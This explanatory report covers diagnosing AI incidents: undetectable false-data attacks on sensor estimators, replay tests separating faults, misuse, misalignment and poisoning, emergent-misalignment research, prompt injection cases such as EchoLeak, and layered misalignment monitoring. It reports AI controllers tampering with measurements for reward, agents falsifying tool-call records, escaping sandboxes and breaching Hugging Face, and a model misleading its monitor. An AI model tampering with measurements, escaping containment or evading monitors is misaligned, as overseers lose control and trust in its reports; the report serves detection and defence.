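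*Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly detection research, says researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. Researchers have continued to use it. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), for instance, reports an F1 score of about 0.98 on SWaT for its detector and compares this with the scores of earlier detectors.

WADI, a similar dataset from a water-distribution testbed, contains a benign fault. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports that somebody recalibrated one of the testbed's sensors between the normal recording and the one with attacks. A detector trained on the old calibration could flag every reading from this sensor, even when there was no attack.

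### False readings that leave the residual unchanged

In the last row of the table of tank readings, all three sensors read 6 cm too high. The estimate is wrong by 6 cm, but the residuals are the same as when the sensors work. The test only checks whether the readings agree with each other, and they still do.

Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in any system with this kind of model. An attacker adds a list of false amounts, *a*, to the readings and chooses them so that *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The new estimate is *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

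(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The term *a* − *Hc* is zero, so the residual is the same with and without the attack, and no threshold can detect the attack. For the tank, *c* is 6 and *a* is 6 cm for each of the three sensors.

In a power grid, the state is a list of voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each node, and the readings are mostly power flows. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In that grid, an attacker could usually set a false value for one chosen angle by changing the readings of ten meters. At the weakest point of each grid, changing four meters' readings was enough to produce some undetectable error. These attacks are difficult because the attacker has to know *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and electrical properties, and power companies normally keep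 this information secret.

The 2009 proof used a simplified linear model of a grid. Hoque and colleagues obtained the same result with the nonlinear model that operators use. On a simulated 14-node grid, they introduced a 4-degree error into one angle, and the average test statistic was 43.6 both with and without the attack.

An attacker who knows only part of the grid makes large changes that contradict each other, and in the simulations these were the easiest to detect. The residual test is therefore still useful. On Islam and Shihavuddin's simulated grids, it flagged every set of readings they had altered without regard to the physics.

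Network telemetry doesn't solve the problem either, although it detects other attacks. Hoque and colleagues trained one type of detector on simulated network traffic, on residuals, or on both, and set each to a false positive rate of about 6%:

| Data | Attack on the pattern of messages | Inconsistent false readings | Consistent false readings (*a* = *Hc*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% detected | 6% | 6% |
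| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A recall of 6% is no better than chance here, because the detectors also flagged about 6% of normal cases. The pattern was similar in real traffic from control systems. A detector with a false positive rate of 2.4% caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports, but only 11% of those that changed a value. It used information about the messages, such as their type and timing, which changing a value doesn't affect.

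### What makes the false readings detectable again

The plant could protect one of the tank's sensors, for example with a separate cable and a locked cabinet. An attacker could then change only the other two, and a 6 cm shift would set off the alarm. The operator would also have to know which sensor to trust, since the protected one would have the largest residual. But if the attacker adds only 3 cm to sensors 1 and 2, the estimate moves by 2 cm and the sum of squares is 5.82, too low to set off the alarm.

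For larger systems, Liu and colleagues proved that an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls at least *m* − *n* + 1 readings. The operator must therefore protect at least *n* readings to rule out such attacks. The protected readings must also be enough to determine the whole state on their own, so that any false shift contradicts at least one of them. The 300-node grid has 299 unknown angles, so its operator would have to protect at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, or 27%.

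Another option is to check the level sensors against a different measurement, such as flow. If the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, a rise of 6 cm requires 600 litres of water. Flow meters that show no extra inflow would contradict the level readings, so an attacker would have to falsify the flow readings too. But if the attacker raises the level readings by only a fraction of a millimetre a minute, the flow meters may not be accurate enough to reveal the discrepancy.

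Hoque and colleagues tested whether the history of the estimates can reveal such slow attacks. One of their tests predicts each new estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors using CUSUM. It detects sudden shifts, but during a slow shift the predicted trend adapts to the false readings.

Their other test uses the fact that angles across a grid tend to move together as demand changes. It learns these common patterns from normal estimates and measures how far each new estimate departs from them. A false shift in one angle breaks the pattern by the same amount however slowly the attacker introduces it. The researchers ran 50 attacks at each speed:

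| Change per step | 14 nodes: trend | 14 nodes: pattern | 118 nodes: trend | 118 nodes: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% detected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

False positive rates were between 1% and 7%. The pattern test was clearly better against slow attacks, but on the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest attacks. An attacker who changes many angles together in a normal-looking pattern might also evade it. The simulated demand was simpler than real demand, so a working grid may have more normal patterns that a false one could resemble.

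Some attackers produce false readings with smaller errors than real ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* finds traces of this in the residuals of all six deep-learning attacks it examines. It uses a two-sided test, which can raise an alarm when a residual is improbably small as well as when it is too large. With normally distributed errors, this test caught at least 97.7% of attacks, at a false positive rate of 5.2%. It wouldn't detect an attacker who adds *a* = *Hc* to real readings, because those readings keep their natural errors.

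### When the AI makes the readings look good

The AI that controls the plant may also be able to falsify readings. If its training rewards it for keeping the tank's readings within limits, it can earn the reward by managing the water or by changing the sensors' calibration. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem from Redwood Research, defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the appearance of a good result without achieving it.

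The researchers built four datasets of text in which measurements and reality sometimes differed, and no AI tampered with anything in the study. In the simplest dataset, a short program places a diamond in a vault, a protector and a robber take actions, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. When all three measurements are positive, the case is a "real positive" if the diamond is there and a "fake positive" if it is gone.

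The other datasets concern an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditor, a text whose edits may hide why someone made them, and programs that pass their tests but may be wrong. In each dataset, a detector gets some trusted examples, which are simple enough to rule out tampering. For the rest, it gets only the measurements and must work out which positive ones are fake.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, hoping that it would learn to represent internally whether the diamond was there. They then trained small classifiers on its activations. They trained one of these to detect tampering, using examples where the measurements disagreed. An attempt to fool three sensors may fool only two, and the classifier might learn from such cases to recognise attempts that fool all three. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach needs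 no labelled examples of successful tampering.

This classifier did best on the profit stories and also beat simple methods on the edited texts. Four techniques beat simple methods on the diamond programs. For the diamond programs and the profit stories, the paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to a classifier trained on the true answers. On the programs with tests, no new technique beat the simplest methods. That dataset contained no strong evidence of failed tampering, and the model was also poor at predicting the test results. Roger and colleagues used models with at most seven billion weights and did not train any AI to evade the detectors, so their results provide little evidence about a capable model that tries to avoid detection.

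Later work by Johnston and colleagues and by Keenan and colleagues on detecting unusual internal processing has had mixed results, and the best results were on backdoors. Backdoors are an easier target in one respect, because an attacker puts them there and the model does not have to work out how to deceive a particular set of sensors.

AI agents have begun to interfere with real records. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR noticed falsified tool-call records that were much like the incomplete attempts Roger and colleagues hoped to use as evidence.

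An AI controller could be a more dangerous source of false readings than an outsider. An outsider has to discover *H* and break into enough sensors, whereas the controller may already have a model of the plant and permission to recalibrate its sensors. It can also time false readings to fit its own commands. Operators should therefore keep at least one sensor that the controller cannot adjust, and record calibration changes in a log that the controller cannot edit. They should also leave that sensor out of the controller's reward, so that training does not encourage the controller to find a way around it.

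## How can the causes be told apart when their signs overlap?

In conversation logs, as in sensor readings, the same pattern often fits several causes. On the Tuesday when the online shop's refunds surged, either a backdoor or a story copied from a forum would have led the agent to pay many accounts that used the same wording. The shop can learn more from replay tests, which rerun a recorded conversation with one thing changed, because the four causes would produce different results.

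### What to change in a replay

The shop should first measure how often the behaviour recurs by resampling. It restores the conversation to the point just before the agent's decision, with the same instructions, messages and tool results, and has the model continue many times. If the agent grants the refund in all 20 reruns, even a few refusals after a change are informative. If it grants the refund in only 20% of reruns, there is a 33% chance that five reruns after a change will all end in refusal even if the change had no effect. With 20 reruns, that chance falls to about 1%.

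The shop can test requests of the same kind from unrelated customers, in their own words. This is more useful than resending the same messages with another customer's account number, which shows only whether the software treats the original account specially. The shop can also replace a suspected trigger with a neutral phrase. In a serving rollback, it keeps the model but restores the earlier system prompt, settings and server configuration. It can also do the reverse, swapping in an earlier model and leaving everything else as it was on Tuesday.

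| Test | Benign fault | Misuse | Alignment failure | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample from the same point | Regular if the input is wrong, irregular if some servers are faulty | Often recurs | Can recur at any rate | A backdoor recurs almost every time |
| Run unrelated customers' requests | Persists | Stops | Persists | A backdoor stops; a poisoned document still works if the agent retrieves it |
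| Remove the suspected trigger | Persists | Persists, unless the phrase is what persuades the agent | Persists | A backdoor stops |
| Restore the old prompt and server | Stops if the fault was there | Usually persists | Persists, perhaps more weakly | Persists if the poison is in the weights |
| Swap in an earlier model | Persists | Usually persists | Stops if the responsible training came later | A backdoor stops if the poison came later |

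Backdoors and alignment failures both persist after a serving rollback, and both may disappear when the shop returns to an earlier model, so it has to tell them apart by removing the suspected trigger. The two rollbacks are more useful for telling faults from alignment failures, since both affect unrelated customers.

The predictions have exceptions. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the prompt, although training had caused it. A fault that affects one group of servers may disappear in a rerun because the request went to a different group.

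The rerun also needs the recorded tool results. If the order database sent wrong delivery dates on Tuesday and somebody has since repaired it, a rerun that looks up the order again will get the right date and refuse the refund. The shop might then wrongly conclude that something else it had changed made the difference. The shop also needs a stand-in for the refund tool that returns the recorded answer, because a test must not pay out real money.

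### Which step to rerun, and how to divide the blame

The step at which an agent does damage may not be the step that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. Language models are bad at finding the responsible step by reading the transcript, with a best result of about 14% on one benchmark.

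Shah's software reruns the agent from each step. Suppose that after reading this message, the agent decides on a refund in 30% of reruns. Rerunning from either the look-up or the decision then leads to a refund 30% of the time, because the agent has to decide again in both cases. Rerunning from any step after the decision almost always leads to a refund. Judged by effect size, the look-up seems as important as the decision, so Shah chooses the latest step at which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference, which is the decision.

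Sometimes two causes do their damage only in combination. Suppose again that the forum story gets a refund 10% of the time on the old version of the shop's model and 90% on the new one, while other customers get one 4% of the time on both. The story adds 6 percentage points on the old version and 86 on the new one. The update adds nothing for other customers and 80 points for those who tell the story. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result, averages these contributions:

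story: (6 + 86) / 2 = 46 points

update: (0 + 80) / 2 = 40 points

Together they account for the full 86-point rise, from 4% to 90%. The shop needs to fix both the misuse and the update, and a report that named only one would leave out nearly half the explanation. Shah applies the same calculation to the steps of an agent's run. In a constructed case where two steps had to go wrong together, the software assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and the exact answer was 0.455 each. Shah has checked the method only on constructed cases.

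### Why a rerun may not match the original

Hosted models can answer the same input differently even at the lowest randomness setting, so Shah recommends reporting how often an unchanged replay reproduces the original action. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* proposes a similar check, a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The difference between them should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of a later difference could be noise.

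Small differences between runs grow as an agent continues. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes replays of a web-browsing agent in which the researchers removed the action it had originally chosen at the first step, then let it carry on. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs had only about half their words in common. If a replay ends well, the removed action may have caused the original failure, or the agent may just have ended up somewhere harmless. Many reruns of a single decision are therefore easier to interpret than a few reruns of a whole task.

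A company that rents its model may also be unable to test an earlier version because the provider no longer offers it. The company can still compare prompts and accounts, but it can't tell whether a problem came with the new model or was already in the old one.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose a company finds that a strange output appears across unrelated accounts, persists after a serving rollback, and occurs only when the input contains a rare string. None of these findings proves a cause, but the company can combine them using Bayes' rule. For each cause, it starts with a prior, the cause's probability before any tests, and multiplies it by the probability of each finding if that cause were true. It then divides each result by the sum of the results for all four causes to get that cause's updated probability.

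The figures in this example are invented:

| | Fault | Misuse | Alignment failure | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Probability of appearing across unrelated accounts | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of surviving a serving rollback | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of needing a rare string | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.00056 | 0.00050 | 0.00101 | 0.00432 |
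| Probability after the three findings | 9% | 8% | 16% | 68% |

For poisoning, the product is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00432. The four products add up to 0.00639, so poisoning's share of the total is 0.00432 / 0.00639, or about 68%.

The most likely cause changes as evidence comes in. After the company learns that unrelated accounts are affected, a fault has a probability of 89%. When the output persists after the rollback, alignment failure becomes the most likely cause at 57%, while poisoning is still at 6%. Poisoning becomes the most likely cause only after the company finds the rare string. A company that stopped after two tests would probably have started changing its reward signals.

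The result depends heavily on the priors. If poisoning caused only 0.2% of such anomalies, with faults making up the difference, its final probability would be 17%, and alignment failure would be the most likely cause at 40%. If all four causes were equally common, the final probability of poisoning would be 93%. A company's own record of past alarms and their explanations would give better priors than published incidents, although it may contain no confirmed cases of poisoning.

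Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the findings are independent once the cause is known, which may not be true for misuse. Unrelated accounts rarely abuse a system in the same way, and when they do, it is often because they have all copied the same text from the internet, so the abuse depends on that text. If the probability of needing a rare string rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for misuse that spans unrelated accounts, the final probabilities are 43% for misuse and 42% for poisoning.

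Counting the same evidence twice is a simpler mistake. If the company removes the string from two copies of the same conversation and treats the results as separate findings, it will calculate a 98% probability of poisoning. But the second test mostly confirms that the first one worked, and adds little evidence about whether somebody planted the string.

### When bad training data makes a model broadly misaligned

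Better replay tests would not always help, because poisoning and alignment failure can produce the same model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) and found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

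Suppose a developer's model starts to behave like this after training on 6,000 programming examples. A saboteur may have written the insecure code in them on purpose, which would be poisoning. Or the developer may have bought a cheap dataset from careless programmers, which would be an alignment failure. If the examples are identical, the same training produces the same model in both cases, so no test of the model can reveal the supplier's motive. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment without bad examples, by using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

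Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the altered models. In some cases, the feature signalled misalignment before the model's test answers had become noticeably worse.

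In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make a model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. An investigator who traces a feature back to such stories may therefore have found the source of the concept but not the data that caused the misaligned behavior.

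In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. How badly a model answered depended largely on how close the question was to the harmful training data, as measured in the original model's activations. If they are right, an investigator could use the questions that draw the worst answers to decide which dataset to check first.

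Detection may be possible before this dispute is settled. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far training moved a model's activations along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. On three held-out datasets, their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous model versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless training can also move the activations a long way. Two versions of a Llama model had moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The monitor could separate them only by using the pattern across all seven directions.

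Comparing the model's answers with those of an earlier version can miss the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a small reasoning model trained on a mix of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. The answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. A company comparing model versions should therefore test them with reasoning both on and off.

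Emergent misalignment can also look like a backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 recipes, some harmful and the rest harmless. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes, such as mentions of fish or the sea. The researchers chose the recipes deliberately, but carelessly mixed data could presumably have the same effect without anyone planting a trigger.

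In the Bayesian example, an alignment failure had only a 0.02 probability of needing a rare string to set it off. If the true figure were 0.2, the final probability would be 65% for alignment failure and 28% for poisoning. The company would then have good reason to check whether related words set off the behavior as well as the exact string does, although some backdoors also respond to approximate triggers.

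To tell the causes apart, the developer needs provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and who changed it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether gradients can link harmful answers to the insecure code in the training data. Even a perfect link would identify only the examples, so the developer would still have to find out who supplied them, whether anyone changed them after delivery, and who approved them. If an employee added the data, the records may not show whether it was sabotage or a mistake, as with the edits to Grok's prompt.

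### When a hidden instruction directs an agent

Prompt injection also mixes the signs of the three causes. When an agent working for an innocent user obeys an outsider's hidden instruction, the log shows a harmful action under the user's account, which looks like misuse. The action also looks like an alignment failure, because neither the user nor the developer wanted it. The cause is corrupted data, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corruption happens while the agent is running, unlike in classical data poisoning.

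EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) tried to diagnose the incident from public information. They could identify the malicious email and the lack of effective filters, but could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. They would have needed the model's full input and its reasoning trace to find out.

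*AgentSentry* (2026) describes four replays that can separate a user's instruction from a hidden one. The agent's decision runs again with the user's request either intact or masked, and with the tool result either intact or cleaned of instructions. No action takes effect during the replays. In a clear case, the results should look like this:

| User's request | Tool result | If the user asked for the action | If hidden text caused it |
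|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Agent acts | Agent acts |
| Masked | Intact | Agent stops | Agent acts |
| Intact | Cleaned | Agent acts | Agent stops |
| Masked | Cleaned | Agent stops | Agent stops |

A hidden instruction in the log did not necessarily cause the agent's behavior. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) includes a case in which an agent read an injected instruction but still completed the user's task, so the user's request was the cause of what it did. In another case, an agent disclosed information mainly because of an instruction in its long-term memory, which came well before the tool calls that made the disclosure. A replay that cleaned only the latest tool result would have left that instruction in place.

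Classifying the incident also depends on provenance. Suppose the shop's returns page contains the sentence "approve every request", and replays prove that this sentence caused the refunds. An attacker may have added it, or an employee may have pasted it in during a test and forgotten to remove it. Replays can't distinguish the attack from the benign fault, because the page, the model and the results would be the same in both cases. The page's edit history can separate them if it records which account made the change and from where.

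### Records that attribution needs

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include training data, rewards, the system prompt and the surrounding software. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. These groups show where a problem arose but not whether anyone intended it, so sabotaged and carelessly chosen training data both count as system factors. The groups still help in deciding which records to keep, because Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the factors it can reveal. User prompts and external information can reveal contextual factors, and change logs can reveal system factors. Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps can help with all three groups.

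For the four causes in the refund surge, the main records would be these:

| What the investigator has to establish | Records needed | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software changed | Versions, settings, change logs, errors from each component | Shop and model provider |
| Whether a customer asked for the behaviour | Full messages, refused attempts, account and payment data | Shop |
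| Whether a document or stored memory gave the instruction | The text as the agent read it, its author and edit history, every write to memory | Shop and the suppliers of its documents |
| Whether training produced the behaviour | Sources of data and feedback, training methods, changes between versions | Model developer |
| Whether the case can be replayed | Exact model version, settings, full input, recorded tool results | Shop and model provider |

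Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, would also log the identity behind every tool call. An agent may act with a customer's permissions or its own, and it may have received the task from another agent. If the log records only "refund agent", an investigator can't trace the task back to whoever assigned it. The researchers also want operators to store the agent's full input in a tamper-evident form, because manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running.

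Even complete records may be hard to put together when the logs are scattered across many machines. According to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant. The machines' clocks can also disagree. If the refund server's clock is three seconds slow and the agent calls the refund tool one second after reading the returns page, the combined log will show the refund two seconds before the page, and an investigator might wrongly rule the page out as a cause. An identifier passed from each component to the next would show the true order without relying on the clocks.

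Companies keep logs of their AI systems only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a policy violation. Some approved customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs it requires, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises a system gradually may go unnoticed for longer. The Act also doesn't specify fields for tool calls or memory writes. If an attacker planted an instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent followed it in September, the log could contain the harmful action but no record of where the instruction came from.

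### How long a diagnosis takes, and how soon the law wants a report

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Sidhu and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of such an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

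Most anomalies that an operator investigates, including wrongly granted refunds, would fall far below this threshold. The definition covers harm from catastrophic risks, as well as deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

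A developer needs part of the diagnosis before it can apply the clause on deception. The developer may have to report that the model falsified monitoring records even if no one has come to harm, but the clause doesn't apply if somebody with a stolen password falsified them. The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty by basing its deadlines on the harm. It allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious incidents.

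Past investigations have often taken longer than 72 hours. Anthropic needed about ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face 23 days after a security tool flagged their port sweep. Anthropic published its diagnosis of its own agents' intrusions in July and withdrew part of it in September. The new laws would not necessarily have covered these cases, but they suggest how much a developer might know when a deadline arrives. A developer can probably finish a serving rollback and a few hundred replays within three days, but tracing training data or comparing records with another company is likely to take longer.

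An early report will therefore often have to give a provisional cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme for AI incidents that would suit such reports because it marks each label as "known" or "potential". A developer could mark misuse as "known" and alignment failure as "potential", and list the tests it has yet to run. Regulators would then be less likely to treat a provisional cause as confirmed.

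In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for analysing incidents afterwards. They also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to prevent this. When a model's weights are public, its developer may never learn of an incident, because the records belong to whoever runs the model. They therefore want reporting to include the companies that deploy models as well as those that build them.

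## Why are most alarms false, and what reduces their number?

A monitor can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose an AI service handles ten million sessions in a month, ten of them harmful, and a fast classifier checks every session. Its recall is 99%, so it flags nearly all of the ten. Its false positive rate is only 0.1%, but with almost ten million harmless sessions, that produces about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore about 0.1%. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, one month's alarms would take 42 people a full working week.

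Axelsson (2000) made this argument about searching computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In the paper's example, a system produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records.

The general formula uses the base rate, *π*, which is the share of all sessions that are harmful. With recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

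precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When harm is as rare as in the example of the ten million sessions, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Halving that rate would remove 5,000 false alarms every month, whereas raising recall to 100% would add one true alarm every ten months.

More checks per session also mean more false alarms. If a monitor checks each token of a 1,000-token answer separately and wrongly flags one token in 100,000, it will flag about 1% of harmless answers, ten times the rate in the example.

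### Adding more checks

The service can pass flagged sessions to slower, more thorough checks. Suppose a reviewer model reads each flagged session, and an investigating agent then examines the sessions the reviewer flags. Assume that each has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that its mistakes are independent of those made by earlier checks.

| After this check | Harmful sessions still flagged | Harmless sessions still flagged | Precision |
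|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewer model | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Investigating agent | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The combined system misses 3% of harmful sessions, compared with 1% for the classifier alone, but a small team could now check every alarm within the hour.

These precision figures hold only for this base rate. If 100 of the ten million sessions were harmful, precision after the same reviewer model would be about 50%. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor will be as precise on its own traffic as it was on someone else's. It usually doesn't know its base rate either, since that would require finding the harmful sessions that its monitors miss.

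Checking only the kinds of sessions where harm is more common also raises precision. If all ten harmful sessions are among the 100,000 that use a risky tool, a classifier that checks only those will raise about 100 false alarms, and its precision will be 9% without any further check. But it will miss any harmful session that doesn't use the tool.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

In practice, successive checks often wrongly flag the same sessions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 false alarms come from professional security testers, whose sessions contain the same commands as real attacks. The reviewer model wrongly flags half of these sessions, and the investigating agent wrongly flags half of those the reviewer flagged. Both still have a 1% false positive rate on the other 9,500. After the reviewer, 345 false alarms remain instead of 100, and after the investigating agent, about 126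 remain instead of one. Precision is then 7% instead of 91%.

A list of registered security tests, with their dates and targets, could clear most of the 126 because it contains information that the transcripts lack. A fourth check that reads the same commands would not help much.

Several checks can also miss the same problem. A second monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning trace might well have been misled by it, as Anthropic's was, into treating everything as simulated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company combines monitoring with sandboxes and other protections so that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit harm. This helps more if the layers fail for different reasons.

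### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of four automated layers followed by human responders. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Any pattern that might be a concern |
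| 1: reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool calls | Deception, unauthorised actions, manipulated evaluations |
| 2: investigating agents | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code to test evidence | Incidents that need intervention, and behaviour worth studying |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | The transcript alongside network logs, other telemetry and earlier incidents | Whether to alert a person |

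OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's most advanced training runs and its internal use of the programming agent Codex go to the reviewer model without passing through the probes. Layer 3 is the most likely to correct mistakes that the other layers share, because it uses records from outside the conversation.

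OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. This sample can reveal common failures. If it contains five harmful sessions, the unflagged traffic probably contains about 100, though the number could be anywhere from about 30 to 230. The sample is much less useful for rare failures, because a single harmful session has only a 5% chance of being in it. Even if the sample contains no harmful sessions, the unflagged traffic could still contain up to about 60.

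Random sampling also produces false alarms. In the example of the ten million sessions, a 5% sample would send the reviewer model 500,000 extra sessions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reviewer would wrongly flag 5,000 of them, compared with only 100 of the sessions passed on by the fast classifier. OpenAI's probes flag sessions more readily than this hypothetical classifier, so the gap is probably smaller there, but an operator has to allow for the sample as well as for the alarms.

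Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that monitoring on this scale added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models covered.

Top-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. However, OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from paging people around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page somebody at night. Alerts from other traffic page people only during working hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. The false positive rate can therefore determine whether a true alarm reaches anybody before morning.

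In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This gives responders a default when they are unsure, but it also means that a false alarm interrupts work if they can't rule it out in time. By late October, the company was developing an automatic version that would pause the activity if nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

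When a case comes from an outside customer, the system can pause the conversation and show the customer what it found, and businesses can send the alerts to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these cases. The customer knows what the agent was supposed to do, and so may be better placed to recognise a false alarm, but in a case of misuse the customer may be the one responsible.

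### What one replayed incident can prove

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach external services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

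The replay shows that the current monitors detect this incident. It provides little evidence about what share of other incidents they would catch, since a monitor that catches only one incident in 20 would still pass a single test 5% of the time. OpenAI also knew what the agents had done when it strengthened the system, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Recorded agents also cannot react, while live agents might change their behaviour after a failed attempt or a warning, and later events would then no longer match the recording.

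Replaying an attack doesn't measure false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every session would pass the test. To estimate precision, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors, with the same settings, on ordinary traffic and have people check the flagged sessions.

The replay also does not test how people respond to the alert. In June, OpenAI's staff received one and let the run continue. The monitors for misaligned behaviour might have given them more information, but were not running on those evaluations. Part of the original failure was therefore a lack of monitoring, which a better classifier could not have fixed.

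During a training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it improved the containment. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune. The incident shows that detection, human review and response can work together under real conditions. It can't be used to estimate recall, because a similar escape that the monitors missed might never have become known.

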